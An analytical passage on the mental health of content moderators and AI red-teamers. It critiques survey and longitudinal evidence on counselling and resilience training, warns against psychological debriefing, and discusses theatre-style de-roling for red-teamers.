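Most moderators in the open survey had a wellbeing service at work, and about two-thirds used it. *Content moderator coping strategies* reports that moderators whose employer offered such a service were less distressed, but that those who used it were no better off than those who didn't. This is disappointing because companies often rely on these services, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

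Surveys can miss the benefit of counselling, mainly because people usually seek help when they feel bad. Suppose counselling lowers a moderator's distress score by 4 points, and those who seek it start at an average of 16 while the others average 12. Both groups will average 12 afterwards, so a survey taken then would find no difference even though the counselling had worked. The same problem may explain why being able to talk to a manager was associated with lower distress, while actually doing so was not.

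The survey also measured use very roughly. It grouped people who had gone once or twice with those who went often, and it didn't record whether the service was trauma therapy or a general wellness session, so the effects of good and poor services could have cancelled out. The better results where a service was available are equally hard to interpret, because an employer that pays for counselling may also treat people better in other ways. A single survey therefore can't establish OSHwiki's claim that a dedicated wellbeing service eased some of the distress in the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed.

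The evidence is clearer on why people distrust a service. About a fifth of moderators worried about its confidentiality, and slightly fewer thought it didn't understand the pressures of the job. Moderators with either worry were more distressed, but neither worry predicted who used the service. In AURA, one worker called the therapy sessions at work "a waste" because the rules didn't allow talk of problems outside work. Another had benefited from coaching. A company can address some of these concerns by paying for a therapist who knows about trauma, doesn't report to the employer and can discuss any part of the evaluator's life. People who don't want to talk may prefer to write. Workers in AURA rated journaling as highly as professional support. An evaluator's journal should leave out details from survivors' accounts.

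Resilience training aims to prepare people before they become ill. The largest recent study of such a programme is *Longitudinal Comparison of Psychological Outcomes of Professional Content Moderators*, by Savio, Balammal and colleagues, which *Frontiers in Psychiatry* accepted in November 2025. They followed 311 moderators whose employer offered them a programme called The TaskUs Method 2.0. The moderators completed questionnaires in their first three months in the job, after 5 to 10 months, and after 11 to 16 months.

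Secondary traumatic stress and perceived stress did not change significantly. Resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly. Savio and colleagues also report a "decline" in burnout, but it is unclear whether burnout eased or got worse. They conclude that moderators in the programme were not at significant risk of growing distress during the study.

The study can't support that conclusion, because it compared the moderators only with their earlier selves. Without a group that had no programme, nobody can tell whether the training kept stress steady or it would have stayed steady anyway. Some moderators gave answers for only part of the period, and if those who became ill were more likely to leave, the later averages would make the group look healthier than it was. All six authors worked for TaskUs, the outsourcing company the programme is named after, so the company was in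 effect assessing its own product. The authors suggest experiments as a next step. TaskUs could run one by offering the programme to some new teams six months before others.

Companies should be careful about which kind of debriefing they offer. OSHwiki recommends regular group and individual sessions in which reviewers talk about difficult cases. A routine conversation with colleagues or a supervisor is reasonable. But in psychological debriefing, a counsellor takes people back through a traumatic event soon afterwards. British clinical guidance advises against using this to prevent PTSD, because trials found no benefit and some evidence of harm. Evaluators who have just read something terrible should be free to talk about it or to go home instead.

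Actors debrief by talking about how it felt to play a part. They combine this with *de-roling*, a deliberate routine for leaving the character behind. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers borrow both. Red-teamers can think of the character as a separate person, or physically mark the beginning and end of the role. Someone working at home could, for example, use a separate computer profile or chat program only for red-teaming. A red-teamer who plays a stalker would log out of that profile when she finishes, then talk to a colleague about what it was like to write the stalker's messages. These practices come from theatre teachers and drama researchers, and nobody has tested them on red-teamers. They take a few minutes, so a team could try them without waiting for a trial, provided that red-teamers are paid for the time.

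Pendse and colleagues also want companies to help red-teamers see their work as a way of bearing witness to harms AI could do. Some red-teamers may find that comforting, especially if they blame themselves for being good at writing as a stalker. This framing will not help much if the company ignores what they report and releases the model unchanged.
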